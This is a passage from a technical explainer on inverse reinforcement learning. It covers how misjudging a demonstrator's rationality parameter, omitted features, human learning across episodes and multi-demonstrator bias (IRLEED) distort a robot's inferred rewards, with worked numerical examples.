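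All three claims are too strong as stated. The first proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, which also depends on the reward. The second proof compares only b = 0 with the limit as b goes to infinity. The third shows that an upper bound on the likelihood falls exponentially, but the likelihood itself can rise at first. For example, a person may be more likely to pick the second best of 16 routes at a moderate b than at b = 0, where every route is equally likely.

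The perfect expert who takes a four-step detour around a restricted zone is a counterexample to the first two. Suppose the zone's true penalty is 5, the learner's prior is uniform from 0 to 20, and the learner assumes b = 0.5. Repeated detours then raise the learner's estimate of the penalty, as described earlier.

| Detours seen | Belief that the penalty is above 16 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 100 | 63% |
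| 1,000 | 97% |

The learner becomes steadily more confident in a wrong answer. A learner that assumed perfection would still give equal weight to every penalty from 4 to 20, so the learner that underestimates b is the more confident of the two. The error is harmless on this floor, where the detour is the right choice. On a floor where the detour takes ten steps, the robot would still take it and lose 5 points.

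Overestimating b can cause the same kind of false confidence. A person with b = 0.69 goes around the zone 70% of the time when its penalty is 5.22. If the learner assumes b = 2.08, its 95% interval for the penalty is 4.20 to 4.61 after 100 trips and 4.39 to 4.43 after 10,000.

Overestimating skill tends to be worse than underestimating it, especially when the learner chooses from a fixed list of rewards. If the learner assumes a high b, one mistake can outweigh many good choices. This misled the learner that assumed b = 2.08 for a cautious driver with b = 0.41.

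Reversing the error gives a much better result. If the cautious driver has b = 2.08 and the learner assumes 0.41, the log odds for the true weights rise by 0.57 per trip, compared with 1.76 under the correct b. The learner still infers the true weights but needs about three times as many trips.

Ghosal and colleagues' simulations showed the same asymmetry. In small grid worlds with 1,000 candidate rewards, a learner that always assumed b = 1 did much worse than one that used the true b when people were very noisy, but it lost less when it underestimated their skill. Underestimation did cause problems when the learner also chose what to ask. In one test, people had b = 0.1 for demonstrations and b = 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed b = 1 for both underrated the comparisons, and using the correct b to choose questions made a substantial difference.

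### Measuring skill with a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues address this by calibrating b first. They give the person four randomly chosen rewards, ask for feedback five times on each, and pick the b that makes those 20 responses most likely. Because these rewards are known, the learner doesn't have to separate preferences from skill. It then keeps this b while inferring an unknown reward from five more responses. In the simulations, the calibrated learner did about as well as one given the true b.

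A single choice between two options supplies at most 0.44 units of relative information about b, so 20 such responses can't estimate b to better than about 34%. A demonstration can supply more because it contains several choices.

The larger difficulty is again the scale problem. The researchers chose the scale of the calibration rewards, and the person's own reward may have a different one. Someone who cares more about their kitchen floor than about points in a calibration exercise will make fewer mistakes in the kitchen, so the learner will overestimate the strength of their preferences relative to the calibration scale. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt a reward on request.

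They tested whether a fitted b could compensate for biases the learner doesn't model. They simulated optimism, pessimism, myopia (here as heavy discounting of the future) and *extremal* bias, in which people focus on the most intense moments of an experience. Fitting b reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. Even where it helped, a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better.

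Myopic people had nearly the same fitted b whichever reward they were pursuing, so a value from calibration carried over to other rewards. For optimistic people, the fitted b varied more between rewards, and with extreme optimism no combination of reward and b fitted their behaviour well. With a discount factor of 0.1, the model fitted myopic behaviour well, but it did so equally well with almost all the candidate rewards. More episodes from a person this myopic would not help much, because their behaviour barely depends on the distant rewards the learner is trying to infer.

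A study with seven people gave some support for calibration. Each person provided five demonstrations, using deliberately slippery controls, and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. For each reward, the researchers fitted b to the person's data from the other four rewards. This improved inference from demonstrations and did not worsen inference from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose between asking for a demonstration and a comparison. Seven people are too few to say how large the benefit would be elsewhere, and because the researchers assigned every reward, the study couldn't test whether calibration carries over to people's own preferences.

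### A purposeful person who looks unskilled

A skilled person can appear careless if they care about something the model leaves out. Suppose one of two routes has an extra road tile, worth one unit in the learner's model. That route is wet on 20% of trips, and the driver hates wet roads. A perfect driver will take it on every dry trip and avoid it on every wet one. If the model has no feature for water, the driver appears to pick the better route only 80% of the time, and the learner estimates the skill parameter as b = log 4 = 1.39. Ten thousand more trips would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

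Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this effect in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's model has no feature for distance from the table. The robot infers the weights and b jointly. If b is low for every plausible set of weights, Bobu and colleagues take that as a sign that the robot's model doesn't capture what the person wants. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues would interpret the same low b as low skill.

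As with user 07, a second run on the same floor can help distinguish these interpretations, because a driver avoiding a puddle will leave the road at the same place each time. Calibration could help too. Someone who has a high b with a known reward and a low b with their own probably cares about something the model omits, although they may also care less about the task.

A missing feature doesn't always lower b. If the route with the extra road tile is always wet, a learner that can adjust the weights may conclude that the driver dislikes roads, and this explanation fits the trips perfectly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model can explain a small amount of input well. More varied input that included a dry road would expose the mistake, but more trips on the same wet road would not.

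### A person who improves between episodes

Many people get better at a task while demonstrating it. Pooling their episodes ignores this improvement and assumes a constant level of noise. Suppose someone makes ten walks to the goal ten steps away, going the right way 60% of the time in the first five and 99% in the last five. Their b rises from 0.41 to 4.60, but the pooled estimate is about 0.69, close to the beginner's level, because the early walks are so long that they supply 83% of the actions. A robot using this estimate to decide how much help to offer would give this person, now an expert, the help meant for a novice.

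Estimates of preferences are affected too. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a demonstrator who updated their estimates of how good each action was after every episode. The grid had 25 possible rewards, so a learner with no data would give the true one a probability of 4%. When the learner wrongly assumed that the demonstrator's behaviour never changed, that probability was barely above 4% after 181 episodes. The earliest episodes were the most misleading. Giles and Chan suggest that this justifies letting people practise before recording them, as is commonly done. Dropping the first few episodes by a fixed rule doesn't cause the bias that comes from dropping long ones, because the rule doesn't depend on how the person performed.

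A learner that models how the demonstrator improves can benefit from that improvement. Giles and Chan constructed four rewards that all lead to the same behaviour once a person has learned the task. No number of expert episodes can tell these rewards apart, but the way a beginner's choices changed in response to the rewards they received did. With b = 5, the learner became almost certain of the right reward over 500 episodes. In most of the cases they tested, it also inferred the reward well when it assumed the wrong settings for how the demonstrator learned, as long as it allowed for some learning.

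### Separating bias from noise across several people

A learner can't tell a personal bias from a real feature of the task when it has only one demonstrator, but with several it can look for what they have in common. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, by Beliaev and Pedarsani, introduces IRLEED, a method that does this. It gives all the demonstrators a shared set of reward weights θ, and gives each person i a deviation εᵢ to represent bias and a rationality coefficient bᵢ to represent noise. Person i then behaves as if their weights were θ + εᵢ.

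IRLEED adjusts these quantities in turn to make the recorded demonstrations more likely. The adjustment to the shared weights is proportional to

Σ bᵢ × (features in person i's episodes − features the model predicts for person i).

If the model predicts fewer road tiles than people use, the weight on roads goes up. A person with b = 2.08 influences this step three times as much as one with b = 0.69. If everyone does share the same weights, this arrangement also makes skill comparable, because the ratio of two people's coefficients no longer depends on the scale.

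In simulated grids, five demonstrators with different biases and noise levels supplied 40 episodes each. Across 121 combinations of bias and noise, IRLEED's policy performed on average 30.3% better than one from standard maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all the episodes as coming from one expert. The improvement was greatest when the demonstrators were strongly biased but not very noisy, a case in which the standard method copies their consistent bias.

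Beliaev and Pedarsani also tested IRLEED on harder tasks, where they built it on an existing method called IQ and compared the two. In a simulated moon landing, with three biased and noisy demonstrators and no further access to the simulator, IRLEED scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, while IQ scored 0.81 times as much. With clean demonstrations, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.99. On two Atari games, with a mixture of recordings from people and a trained program, IRLEED scored 17% higher than IQ on average.

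Even with these scores, IRLEED may not have recovered each person's bias and skill, because the true weights are not the only ones that fit. Adding any amount to the shared weights and subtracting it from everyone's deviation leaves their behaviour unchanged. In the harder tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage such solutions by penalising large deviations, which in effect assumes that people's biases roughly cancel out. The simulated biases in the grids did roughly cancel out, because the researchers drew them at random around zero.

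Real biases may not average out across drivers. Suppose the true weight on roads is 1, but five equally reliable drivers behave as if it were 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. A penalty on squared deviations from a shared weight is smallest when that weight is 1.4. More episodes from each driver would measure the five values more precisely, and more drivers with the same tendency would make 1.4 look better supported, but neither would bring the estimate closer to 1.
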